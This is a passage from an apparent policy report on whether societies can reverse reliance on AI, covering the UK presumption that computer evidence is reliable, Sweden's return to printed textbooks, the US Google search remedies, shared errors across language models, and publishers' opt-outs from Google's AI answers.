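Bringing back section 69 would be much more work than keeping it would have been. Few cases involved computers in 1984, but software now produces evidence in high-volume prosecutions such as driving offences, and the ministry warned that the old wording could today cover every text message and email. In a call for evidence that closed on 15 April 2025, it suggested limiting any reform to material that software generates, including AI output, and excluding what a device merely records. The reform would cover accounting systems and automated fraud detection,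 but not photographs or text messages. The ministry would also exclude breathalyser readouts, which seems inconsistent because a breathalyser calculates its result. The reason may be the large number of drink-driving cases.

Nearly a year after the call for evidence closed, ministers still had not announced a decision. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption that computer evidence is reliable and required court rules under which parties could challenge it (Parallel Parliament). The government preferred to work through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Several peers welcomed this as progress, but one complained that it "leaves in place the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would challenge a system they had no access to. The House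 did not vote on the amendment. By March 2026, Parliament had corrected the results of trusting one computer system, but the presumption still applied to computers in general.

An expiry date might have helped. If Parliament had suspended section 69 for ten years instead of repealing it, it would have had to reconsider the subject around 2010, the year of Misra's trial and a year after *Computer Weekly* published subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon. The Post Office would no doubt have told Parliament that the system was robust, as it told everyone else. But ministers would have had to make a positive case for the presumption that computers work properly, and its opponents would not have needed to find parliamentary time to challenge it.

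Police are meanwhile relying more on software in disclosure, which the presumption hardly affects. Officers must describe material they have gathered that could be relevant, to help prosecutors decide what the defence should see. The average fraud case now contains over four million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. The government plans to legislate so that AI can help review them, and a new national centre will pilot tools that summarise this material and aims to extend them to all forces in 2027. These summaries are not evidence in court, so rules on admissibility would not catch their mistakes. If a summary omits the one email that supports the defendant's story, her lawyers may never know to ask for it.

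### Sweden's return to printed textbooks

Among these cases, only Sweden tried to return a task to an older method. Schools use screens to decide which knowledge reaches children and in what form, though screens are not an authority in the way a rating agency is. Swedish schools had moved a long way towards laptops and online material, partly because of official policy. From 2019, even the preschool curriculum required digital tools.

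In 2023 Sweden's education minister, Lotta Edholm, rejected the National Agency for Education's plan for another digital strategy. The government set aside 685 million kronor for books that year, or roughly 600 kronor for each pupil in compulsory school, enough for perhaps two or three textbooks. It set aside about 500 million for each of the next two years. A 2024 law strengthened pupils' right to textbooks, and the government also dropped the requirement for digital tools in preschools.

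The minister's supporters pointed to PIRLS, an international reading test for ten-year-olds, in which Sweden's average fell from 555 in 2016 to 544 in 2021. The Karolinska Institute, a medical university, backed her in a statement criticising the evidence behind the digital strategy. Experiments give the policy some support. *Don't throw away your printed books*, a 2018 review by Delgado and colleagues, combined 54 studies with more than 170,000 participants and found that people understood texts somewhat better on paper. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Paper had this advantage for informational texts, but not in studies that used only stories.

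Most of those experiments compared one text in two formats over a single sitting, so they are limited evidence about the effects of nine years of schooling. Research on younger children is also less one-sided than the political debate. A 2021 review of 39 studies by Furenes, Kucirkova and Bus found that children up to the age of eight did better with paper when the digital version was otherwise much the same book, but that well-designed digital additions to the story could reverse the result. The 2021 PIRLS test took place during the pandemic, and Sweden still scored above most participating countries. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University in Melbourne, thought the government was attacking technology for political effect and that technology was only one part of a complicated issue.

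If reading test scores improve, it will be hard to tell how much the books contributed. The government offered the money for them nationally instead of starting with some districts chosen at random, and it changed its policy on phones in schools during the same period. The amount spent also doesn't show how often pupils open the books.

Sweden's return to printed textbooks was cheap and quick compared with the other cases. Sweden still had most of what it needed to teach from books, because publishers still sold them and most teachers had used them. A country that waited until all its teachers had trained with screens and its publishers had stopped printing textbooks would also have had to pay to retrain teachers and restart print publishing. Each Swedish school could also return to books without waiting for others, whereas a university that drops the impact factor has to consider what other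 universities will think of its graduates.

### One judgement or many uses

A credit rating serves a single purpose, and regulations mention ratings explicitly, so agencies carrying out section 939A could find and delete those references. Much of the reliance on AI is not written into any rule. A town council might use the same model to translate letters, summarise planning law and answer residents' questions because individual employees found it useful. In that case, there would be no privilege for Parliament or Congress to repeal, and the council would need a different substitute for each task.

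This breadth also has an advantage, because people can stop using AI for one task and keep it for others. The council could go back to human translators and keep the AI for planning law. A single department could make that decision, which is smaller than abandoning AI altogether. An investor who stops trusting ratings has no such partial option, since he must either accept the grade or judge the borrower himself. Societies may therefore be more likely to reverse AI's influence task by task, without anyone deciding to reverse it everywhere.

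Most people also do not need to use AI just because others do. Impact factors and credit ratings survive partly because they are shared standards. A scientist's score is useful because the committee recognises it, and a bond's rating is useful because the next buyer does. Someone who looks things up in a library instead of asking a chatbot takes longer but does not lose standing with others. This would change if AI began to issue scores that strangers accepted from one another, such as scores for job applicants or for the credibility of news sites. Those scores would be as narrow as credit ratings and probably about as hard to remove.

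Anyone can check old credit ratings for errors by comparing them with the defaults that followed, and a patient librarian can recalculate a journal's impact factor. Outsiders could not examine the Post Office's Horizon software, however, and its victims needed almost twenty years to prove in court that it was faulty, which the Post Office already partly knew. The subpostmasters had at least received the same kind of false shortfall, so they could recognise one another's stories when they finally met. An AI service gives different answers to millions of people, most of whom never compare them, so a fault could affect many users without any of them seeing a pattern.

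## Using competition law to keep rival suppliers available

Someone who doubts an AI service's answer can ask another company's service the same question, if a good enough one exists. Competition law is the main legal tool for keeping such rivals in business. It can make it possible to switch suppliers, but it does little to help a society return a task from AI to people.

### How a dominant supplier keeps its lead

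Most people keep whichever search engine their phone or browser came with, so Google pays phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to make its engine the default. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which Judge Amit Mehta chose the remedies in the American case against Google. Being the default brings Google more queries, and with them more data on which results people click. Click data helps most with rare searches, such as the fault code of a discontinued boiler, which a small search engine might receive once a year and Google every week. Better results attract more users and advertisers, and Google uses the advertising revenue to keep paying for default placement.

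AI answer services depend on search too. Retraining a language model takes weeks or months, so to answer a question about this morning's news, the service sends a query to a search engine, reads the pages that come back and writes its answer from them, a process called grounding. A company with an excellent model but poor search will give poor answers on current subjects. OpenAI once asked Google for search results to ground ChatGPT, and Google declined. OpenAI also had quality problems with outside search providers and started building its own index of the web.

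Each of the usual remedies acts on a different part of this advantage:

| Remedy | Advantage it reduces | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive deals | Defaults | A chance to bid for a place on the phone |
| Data sharing | Query data | Lessons from searches it never received |
| Compulsory licensing | Scale | Use of the leader's technology or results while it builds its own |
| Portability | Users' switching costs | Customers who can bring their files and settings |
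| Break-up | Control of distribution | A browser or operating system with a neutral owner |

### The Associated Press, Bell and Microsoft

In the early 1940s the Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 American newspapers that pooled their news. Its by-laws barred members from selling that news to outsiders and let them obstruct a local competitor's admission. The *Chicago Sun*, a new paper competing with the *Chicago Tribune*, could not join. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court upheld an order that barred AP from rejecting applicants because they competed with existing members. Justice Hugo Black wrote that public welfare depends on the spread of information from "diverse and antagonistic sources". AP changed its rules and admitted the *Sun*.

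More newspapers could compete after the ruling, but they could do so by printing the same AP reports. AP's main rival, United Press, had sold news to papers that AP excluded. It merged with a smaller agency in 1958 and went bankrupt in the 1980s. The decline of afternoon newspapers, its best customers, probably hurt it more than the ruling did. Still, giving more companies access to the leading source can help them compete without increasing the number of sources.

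The 1956 settlement with the Bell telephone system provides better measurements. Bell had to license its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, for free and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared other companies' later citations of these patents with their citations of similar patents that Bell did not own. Citations of the Bell patents rose by roughly 17% over the first five years, which suggests that more inventors were building on them. Young and small companies accounted for much of the increase. But citations did not increase in telecommunications itself, where Bell still controlled the equipment market and other companies had nobody to sell to, even with a free licence.

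Microsoft faced competition cases in the United States and Europe. American courts found that it had protected its Windows monopoly by obstructing Netscape's web browser. A trial judge ordered a break-up in 2000, but an appeals court set that order aside the next year. The eventual decree let computer makers promote rival software and made Microsoft disclose technical information that other programs needed to work with Windows. The decree came too late to save Netscape. Microsoft's browser later lost its lead to Firefox and Chrome, though Windows still runs most desktop computers. Some lawyers think the decree protected the young Google from similar treatment, which is plausible but hard to test.

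The European Commission's remedies against Microsoft show how much a remedy's effect depends on its design. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, and the reduced one made up about 0.005% of European sales of Windows XP. From 2010 Microsoft also had to show European users a screen offering a choice of browsers. It then left the screen off about 15 million computers for more than a year, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million.

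### The case against Google search

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and a larger group of states followed in December. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used exclusive agreements with companies such as Apple, Mozilla and Samsung to illegally maintain monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside results. He also accepted that Google had the best search engine and had earned part of its success.

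AI changed the case between the two trials. No witness at the first trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search, but the first witness at the second trial did. The plaintiffs now wanted to revive competition in search and to stop Google from extending its dominance into AI. Google replied that the AI business was already highly competitive and that further restrictions would unfairly hold it back.

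The plaintiffs' most dramatic proposal was to force Google to sell its browser, Chrome, whose default search setting accounts for about 20% of American searches. Their economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would move about 7% of the market to rivals. Mehta rejected the proposal in September 2025. He was not convinced that illegal conduct had contributed enough to Google's dominance to justify a break-up, or that milder remedies would fail without one. The case covered only the American market, but more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States. Chrome also relies on Google's systems for security, storage and sign-in, and he expected the browser to be worse if it were separated from Google.

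Mehta found it harder to reject a ban on paying for defaults. Chipty estimated that a ban could move 31% of the market. Mehta considered that figure speculative, but he agreed that the payments discourage change. He objected to the ban's side effects. Mozilla said that losing Google's money could put its Firefox browser out of business, and phone companies warned of higher prices. If Apple kept Google as its default anyway because customers preferred it, Google would save billions of dollars and lose nothing. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

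He accepted this risk because investors, who had once avoided search companies, were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI firms that might compete with Google. At the end of 2024, OpenAI put its own share of the American chatbot market at about 85% and that of Gemini, Google's chatbot, at 7%. The remedies bind only Google, so they could help a different company become the dominant supplier of answers.

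### What the judgment requires

Mehta set the terms on 5 December 2025 in the District Court's *Final Judgment* (2025). The judgment took effect 60 days later and lasts six years, until early 2032, unless the court extends it or ends it early. Google may still pay for default placement, but each agreement must end within a year. Google may not make one of its products a condition of getting another, for example by refusing to license Google Maps to a phone maker that declines to install Gemini.

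Google argued for looser rules on AI because it had no market power there and AI had played no part in the original violation. It also claimed that Microsoft ties its Copilot assistant to other products. Mehta answered in the District Court's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Google had offered no evidence about Copilot, and that the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to keep Google on equal terms with them. He relied partly on the Microsoft decree, which had also covered newer technologies that could do the same job as the products in the original case. The limits apply to an AI product only if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide range of subjects, which excludes tools such as AI photo editors.

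The one-year limit on Google's contracts works rather like the expiry date on England's printing act. Google's partners had usually renewed their agreements without seriously considering anyone else. Now they must decide again every year, and rivals know when to bid. Google can still outbid them and probably will in most years.

The judgment also gives help to "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies. An applicant must show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising, meet security standards and requalify every year. Mehta named OpenAI, alongside Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, as a company that should have no trouble requalifying. Qualified competitors can get three kinds of help:

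- **The web index.** Google must supply, at marginal cost, a list of the pages in its index, with the date it first saw each one, the date of its last visit and a spam score.
- **User data.** At least twice, Google must share the data about searches and clicks that it uses to build two of its ranking systems. It need not disclose the ranking methods or its AI models.
- **Search results.** Google must license its ranked results for five years. In the first year, a competitor may use them for up to 40% of its American queries, and that limit then falls, so that the competitor has to build its own search engine.

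Competitors may present the licensed results in their own way. Google had wanted to impose its usual display rules, but the plaintiffs feared "a world of Google clones". But Mehta agreed with Google that competitors should not train language models on the results.

A field experiment by Allcott and colleagues, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), suggests that shared data may not help an established rival much. The researchers estimated that with Google's data, the share of Bing users who click on a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, and that Bing would gain only about one percentage point of the market. Asking Google users to choose a search engine had a similarly small effect. Experience with Bing mattered more, as a third of the Google users who accepted payment to try it for two weeks wanted to keep it. The experiment covered desktop computers and a search engine that already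 had plenty of data. A small newcomer might gain more, as Mehta pointed out.

### Two appeals and a slow start

Google appealed in January 2026. It argued that it had won its default agreements by offering a better product and that the remedies were unlawful, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. It also warned that sharing data could harm advertisers and threaten users' privacy. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it told the appeals court, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The privacy objection has some force even if Google's other arguments are wrong. People search for information about their illnesses and debts, and Mehta accepted that the data might remain highly sensitive even with safeguards.

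The plaintiffs also appealed because they thought the remedies were too weak. In July they asked the appeals court to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State enforcers argued in October that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). This objection to the judgment is serious, because an annual auction does little for a newcomer if one bidder is still spending the profits of an illegal monopoly. But the states' remedy would also end Google's payments to Mozilla, which makes one of the few independent browsers left.

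Google had meanwhile asked Mehta to suspend the sharing of data and search results during the appeal, but not the limits on contracts, including those for Gemini, the business news site PYMNTS reported. He refused in May 2026, reasoning that the sharing was still months away, so nobody could yet say what harm it would do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (Perlman, 2026) notes that Google may ask again once a competitor is about to get access.

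The preparations were slow. Google complained that the enforcers were demanding measures beyond the court's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). On 30 October Mehta said he was concerned about the continuing delays (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The appeals court then scheduled arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). In December 2026, more than six years after the first complaint, the limits on contracts were in force, but the help for competitors was behind schedule and either side's appeal could still change it.

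Delay matters less for the licensed search results than for the user data. Google had proposed that every licence should end with the judgment, so it could have gained by drawing out negotiations. Mehta instead gave each competitor five years from the day it signs, but the duty to share user data still ends with the judgment. MLex warned in a commentary that by the time the court reconsiders stronger remedies, "the world may have moved on". This resembles the problem Collingridge described, because the court waited for proof of harm and by then the market had begun to change into a different one.

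### European rules on gatekeepers and switching

The European Union's Digital Markets Act tries to avoid this delay by setting duties in advance, so regulators do not first have to prove that a company broke competition law. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms connect businesses with consumers. Since March 2024, Google has had to offer European users a choice of search engine and browser, stop favouring its own services in search results, and share search data with rival search engines on fair terms.

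The data-sharing duty has created a conflict between privacy and usefulness. Google leaves out queries that too few people have made, because a rare query can identify the person who typed it. DuckDuckGo complained that this removed about 99% of distinct queries, including the unusual ones that a small search engine most needs. The same conflict exists under the American judgment, which leaves the safeguards to the plaintiffs and a technical committee. A filter strict enough to satisfy every privacy concern could leave competitors with data only on the searches they already handle well.

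The act's list of covered services includes search engines and virtual assistants but does not mention AI chatbots, which might count as either or neither. The act also requires data to be shared only with providers of search engines. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether chatbot providers could receive it. It opened a second set on giving rival AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. The American court had already settled whether AI companies could receive Google's data by counting them as competitors from the start. The European law imposes duties more quickly, but it can take a long time to establish whether they cover a product its drafters did not have in mind.

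Part of a separate law, the EU's Data Act, covers businesses that want to leave a supplier of cloud computing or other data-processing services. Most of the Act has applied since September 2025. A supplier can require no more than two months' notice, after which it normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unworkable. Suppliers may charge for switching only what it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. They must also let customers export their data in a usable form.

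These rules should help with AI systems that companies rent through the cloud, though how far they cover a particular chatbot depends on how its supplier provides it. They deal with only some of the switching costs that Tran described for public services. A hospital could take its records and the examples it had used to adapt a model, but normally not the adapted model itself if the supplier owned the underlying system. It would still face the rebuilding and retraining that slowed the Pentagon's move away from Claude.

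### Competing services that make the same mistakes

If all these measures worked, people could choose among several good AI answer services, but they would not necessarily rely on AI any less. In terms of Arthur's adoption model, competition among AI companies can increase AI's lead over human-written sources. The Google remedies may also have this effect, since Mehta was counting on AI companies to challenge Google's search engine. He rejected a proposal to give publishers more control over how Google uses their work because it was unrelated to the illegal agreements.

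Having several suppliers also protects people from error only if the suppliers make different errors. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, copy one another's methods and sometimes train on other models' output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to test questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than they would by chance. Models from the same company were especially likely to share errors. More accurate models also tended to share errors, even when different companies had made them, so rivals may be becoming more similar as they improve.

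Open-ended questions give similar results. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues tested a wide range of models on such questions. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the replies were versions of two ideas, that time is a river or that it is a weaver. Such repetition matters little in a metaphor, but it would matter more in advice about which causes of a war to study or which explanations of a symptom to consider. People repeat one another's metaphors too, so the finding would mean more with a comparison group of human writers answering the same requests.

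A second opinion catches fewer mistakes when the two sources share errors. Suppose two services each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would fail on about one question. If half of each service's errors overlapped, both would fail on five. If they gave the same wrong answer to three of those five, a user who consulted both would see three mistakes confirmed and would probably trust those answers more for having checked.

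However, rival assistants can differ widely in quality. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers overall, but in 76% of Gemini's, more than twice the rate of any of the others. Most of the difference came from poor sourcing. Switching from Gemini to a rival could therefore have helped a good deal at the time, even if all four had learned from similar text. The tests of shared errors mostly examined models answering without looking anything up, whereas these assistants could search the web.

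A company with its own search index may find pages that others miss. But if several companies base their answers on Google's results, the same missing or misleading page can affect them all, as one news agency's mistake could once appear in every newspaper that used it. The falling limit on licensed results therefore has a benefit beyond competition. It pushes rivals to find sources for themselves, although it does not require them to find different ones.

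An institution that pays for a second AI supplier as a safeguard can check whether the two suppliers make the same mistakes. A town council, for example, could give both services a few hundred questions about planning law to which its own lawyers know the answers, and count how often both give the same wrong answer. If their mistakes usually match, the second contract will protect the council from an outage or a price rise, but the council will still need its lawyers to catch errors.

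## Protecting the publishers that AI answers draw on

Restoration requires independent sources that still exist. If the only newspaper that reported a planning dispute has closed, people will not be able to find out what happened from a second AI service or by looking it up by hand. Many independent sources depend on readers who arrive from search engines, and AI answers may be reducing those visits.

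### How AI answers reduce visits

Google used to answer most questions with a list of links and short extracts. Readers who wanted more had to click, and the publisher earned money from advertisements or subscriptions. Google now puts an AI summary called an AI Overview above many of these lists, and its AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* reports that Google grounds AI Overviews in its own search results and cites pages that support them. The answers use publishers' work, but readers may have no reason to visit their sites.

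Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), collected figures from a group of news and press publishers. Google supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined, according to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026).

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) reports that they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. Pew also compared different searches, and questions that AI can answer easily may have attracted fewer clicks even without a summary.

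Authoritas, a search-analytics company, studied British news searches in April 2025 for a legal complaint to the CMA. Publishers' click rate was 47.5% lower on desktop and 37.7% lower on phones when an AI Overview appeared (Brooker, 2025, *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*). Google replied that the study used outdated estimates and unrepresentative searches, and that it had not seen dramatic drops in total traffic to websites.

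Both could be right. Only 12.2% of the 3,500 search terms produced an AI Overview. If every term normally brought publishers the same number of clicks, losing nearly half the clicks on an eighth of the terms would have cut their desktop visits from search by about 6%. For health terms, half of which produced an AI Overview, the loss would have been about 24%. The total therefore depends heavily on how often Google shows AI answers. AI Mode did not reach Britain until July 2025.

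Some of the decline probably has other causes. The marketing agency Seer Interactive analysed 3,119 search terms for 42 clients, according to Sostav's *Google AI Overviews снижает кликабельность на 60%*. Over about 15 months from mid-2024, the click rate fell by 61% for searches with AI Overviews and by 41% for searches without them. If both rates would have fallen by 41% anyway, AI Overviews removed about a third of the clicks that would have remained. Google could test this better than anyone by hiding AI answers from a random sample of users and counting their visits to other sites.

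### Britain's opt-out rules

Until 2026, publishers had no good way to let Google list their pages without also letting it summarise them. They could block extracts, but this also removed the preview text that persuades people to click. In research published in 2019, Google found that cutting previews in much the same way reduced traffic by 45%. Another control, Google-Extended, kept pages out of the training of future Gemini models, but Google could still use them in AI Overviews, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data* explains.

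On 3 June 2026, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI answers and AI training without lowering their ordinary search ranking. Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, give readers a clear way to reach them, and tell publishers how users respond to their content. The order covers answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Publishers feared that Google might retaliate against them in other countries, so the CMA added a provision against this.

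Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withdraw individual pages from AI answers. A newspaper could then withhold its investigations while still allowing AI answers to use its recipes. Google objected that this would require constant re-crawling of websites and confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling. Google later accepted that page-level controls were feasible but said it needed nine months to build them.

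The CMA declined to require separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also rejected a proposal that Google use one crawler for search and another for AI, which Google said would cost it more than £150 million a year. It matters more for reversal that Google does not have to remove what its models have already learned from a page, and that it may still use a withdrawn article if it finds it in an open-source dataset.

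On the day of the order, Google began testing a switch in Britain that lets publishers opt whole sites out of AI features, and it opened the switch to sites worldwide on 31 August. The switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Publishers must opt out of all three or none, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*. Some publishers expect that opting out would also remove them from the carousel of top stories that Google now places inside AI Overviews, but Google has not said whether it would.

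In Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, Stuart Forrest, a former executive at Bauer Media, objected to including publishers by default. If publishers had to opt in, he said, Google would have to show them why they should. Under an opt-out, publishers had to find their own reasons to leave, and for the first six months they had no click figures to help them.

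### What the click data shows

Google released the figures worldwide on 1 December, two days before the deadline. They show how often a site's links appear in AI features, how often people click them, and the click rate. Google said that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features have a higher click rate there than in search overall, according to Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally*.

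Early independent checks were less encouraging. Search Engine Journal reported that Nati Elimelech, a search consultant, combined figures from 10 sites, leaving out online shops. People clicked 2.7% of the time that a link appeared in an AI feature, compared with 7.1% for web search as a whole. The real gap was probably wider, because the web figure includes the AI results, which lower it, and a logging error on three of the 30 days inflated the AI rate.

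These results do not contradict Google's claim, because Google counted every site equally, while Elimelech gave more weight to sites whose links appeared more often. Weighting can change the average a great deal. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* combined another group of sites and found an average AI click rate of 0.15%, but one site accounted for 93% of the appearances. Without that site, the average would have been about 0.7%.

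Click rates also vary by type of page. Lily Ray, another consultant, looked at more than 30 sites and found that giveaways often had AI click rates of 13% to 21%, while collections of quotations had rates close to zero. Definitions, reference pages and lists of the best products also did badly. People still visit pages where they have to do something, but they often skip pages that only give information, which are closer to what restoration would need.

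None of these figures measures lost visits. A click rate can fall because people click less or because links appear more often. At one site owned by Candr Media, the rate halved in a year although clicks held up reasonably well, its chief executive told Digiday's *Media Briefing*. The AI reports go back only to May 2026, so publishers can't use them to compare traffic before and after AI Overviews began. They also combine AI Overviews with AI Mode and omit individual searches, which Google says it withholds for privacy, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

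Google now tags clicks that people in the UK make on ordinary links in AI features, so British publishers can see whether those readers stay longer or subscribe more often than others. The CMA preferred this to making Google supply its own measure of click quality, which publishers would have trusted less.

### Why publishers stay in

Four people in publishing told Digiday that even low click rates would not persuade them to leave Google's AI features, because competitors would take their place. Some publishers also sell advertisers help with appearing in AI answers, and leaving would damage that business.

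Each publisher can be right to stay even if all of them would do better by leaving. Suppose that a publisher's earnings depend on its own choice and everyone else's:

| | All others stay | All others leave |
|---|---|---|
| **It stays** | 100 | 140 |
| **It leaves** | 90 | 130 |

Each publisher earns 10 more by staying, whatever the others do. So every publisher stays and earns 100, although each would earn 130 if they all left.

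Setting a common date, as Sweden did for its drivers, would not solve this, because a publisher gains by staying after the others leave. The publishers would need a binding agreement, or a rule that made staying cost each of them more than 10.

In 2014 Axel Springer, a large German publisher, partly withdrew from Google on its own by stopping it from showing extracts from four of its websites without payment. Axel Springer reported that within two weeks, visits from Google's search results had fallen by about 40% and visits from Google News by about 80%. It then let Google use the extracts for free.

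Türkiye's competition board reasoned that publishers who do not use an opt-out have not necessarily chosen freely to take part, because they depend on Google's traffic and cannot be sure how leaving would affect it. *When Search Becomes The Answer* (2026), an account by the law firm BASEAK, describes the interim measures the board imposed on 8 October 2026. Google must treat comparable publishers alike in its AI answers, negotiate licences in good faith, and base licence terms on objective and transparent criteria. The measures apply while the board investigates whether Google broke the law.

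In July the European Commission, which has its own open investigation, sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their decision, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Their answers could help determine whether the opt-out resolves the case or Google faces a fine. But replies were due on 28 August, three days before Google opened the opt-out worldwide and three months before it released any click figures, so most publishers had to predict how they would use a control they had never tried.

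### Whether AI answers would get worse

The figure of 130 depends on AI answers getting worse when publishers leave, which would send readers back to the publishers' own sites. If the answers stayed just as good, publishers who left together would lose their links and gain nothing. Each might then earn only 90, and the whole group would do best by staying in.

The limited evidence suggests that Google could do without many publishers. The CMA does not expect quality to fall significantly if publishers withdraw their content from AI training, because Google has a large existing index and could pay for content it needs. The CMA did not test what happens when current articles disappear from answers. The Turkish board examined one sample search for which five publishers had reported the same essential facts, and Google's AI cited only some of the five publishers. If one of them had left, the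 answer might hardly have changed.

In late 2024, Google tested the value of news to its ordinary search business by hiding European news publishers' pages from 1% of users in eight EU countries. It reported that usage fell by less than 1% and that advertising revenue did not measurably change. Google stood to benefit from this result because it was negotiating payments with publishers. Revenue is also a poor measure of whether people were well informed.

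The only newspaper that covers a town council is harder to replace. If it withdrew its reports, an AI service might have no information about the council, or might rely on a councillor's press release. Answers could get worse on a larger scale if good publishers withdrew and poor ones stayed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. Worse answers might not help the publishers that withdrew, because readers would return to them only if they noticed the decline.

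From March 2027, publishers could test this with page-level controls. Several newspapers could withdraw their coverage of randomly chosen subjects from AI answers for a month. They could ask journalists to grade the AI answers on those subjects, and compare visits to the withdrawn coverage with visits to the rest. They would need a competition lawyer's advice first, since a joint withdrawal might look like a boycott.

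### Payment and collective bargaining

Payment could keep publishers going even if fewer people visited their sites. In the example, Google doesn't need to pay a publisher that bargains alone, because leaving would cut that publisher's earnings from 100 to 90. If all the publishers could credibly threaten to leave together, each would want to be paid at least 30 to stay.

Australia passed a law in February 2021 to offset publishers' weak bargaining position. It let the government designate platforms that would have to negotiate with news publishers, who could bargain as a group. If the two sides failed to agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week until the government softened the law.

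The government never designated a company, but the threat worked for a while. Google and Facebook signed more than 30 deals, which Rod Sims, the regulator behind the law, estimated to be worth over A$200 million a year. The terms were secret, and Facebook refused a deal with the public broadcaster SBS. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, announced it would not renew its agreements. Nine Entertainment, one of the largest publishers, soon cut about 200 jobs and gave the loss of Meta's money as one reason.

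Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta responded that August by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram. *Old News, New Reality* (2024), a study by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms after a year. About 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media altogether. Early figures showed no drop in Canadians' use of Facebook, which suggests that Meta could do without the publishers that had asked it for payment.

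Google stayed and agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption from the law's bargaining rules. A single organisation shares out the money, mainly according to how much journalistic work each outlet pays for, with a cap on broadcasters' share. This is more open than Australia's private deals and gives small publishers a better chance, but the total is fixed and has little to do with how much Google uses any publisher's work.

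AI licensing so far looks more like the Australian arrangement. In Türkiye, Google offered many publishers standard terms under a pilot programme. Several complained that they could barely negotiate and did not know how Google had calculated their payment. In Britain, the CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, but some publishers doubt this and want the CMA to start work now on fair payment terms. The CMA has promised to consider further measures if necessary.

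A publisher that relies on an AI company's payments may survive but not be very independent of that company, as the job losses at Nine suggest. In December 2024 the Australian government proposed a charge on large search and social media companies, which they could reduce by signing deals with publishers. A company would have to pay even if it dropped news altogether. The proposal did not clearly cover companies that offer only a chatbot.

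## What transparency requirements can and cannot do

Google had to give British publishers click figures, which help them decide whether to stay in its AI answers. Schools, courts and governments that rely on AI face similar decisions, usually with less information. Transparency rules could supply more, but information helps a society change course only if someone measures the right thing, someone independent can read the result, a body with power acts on it, and a better alternative exists.

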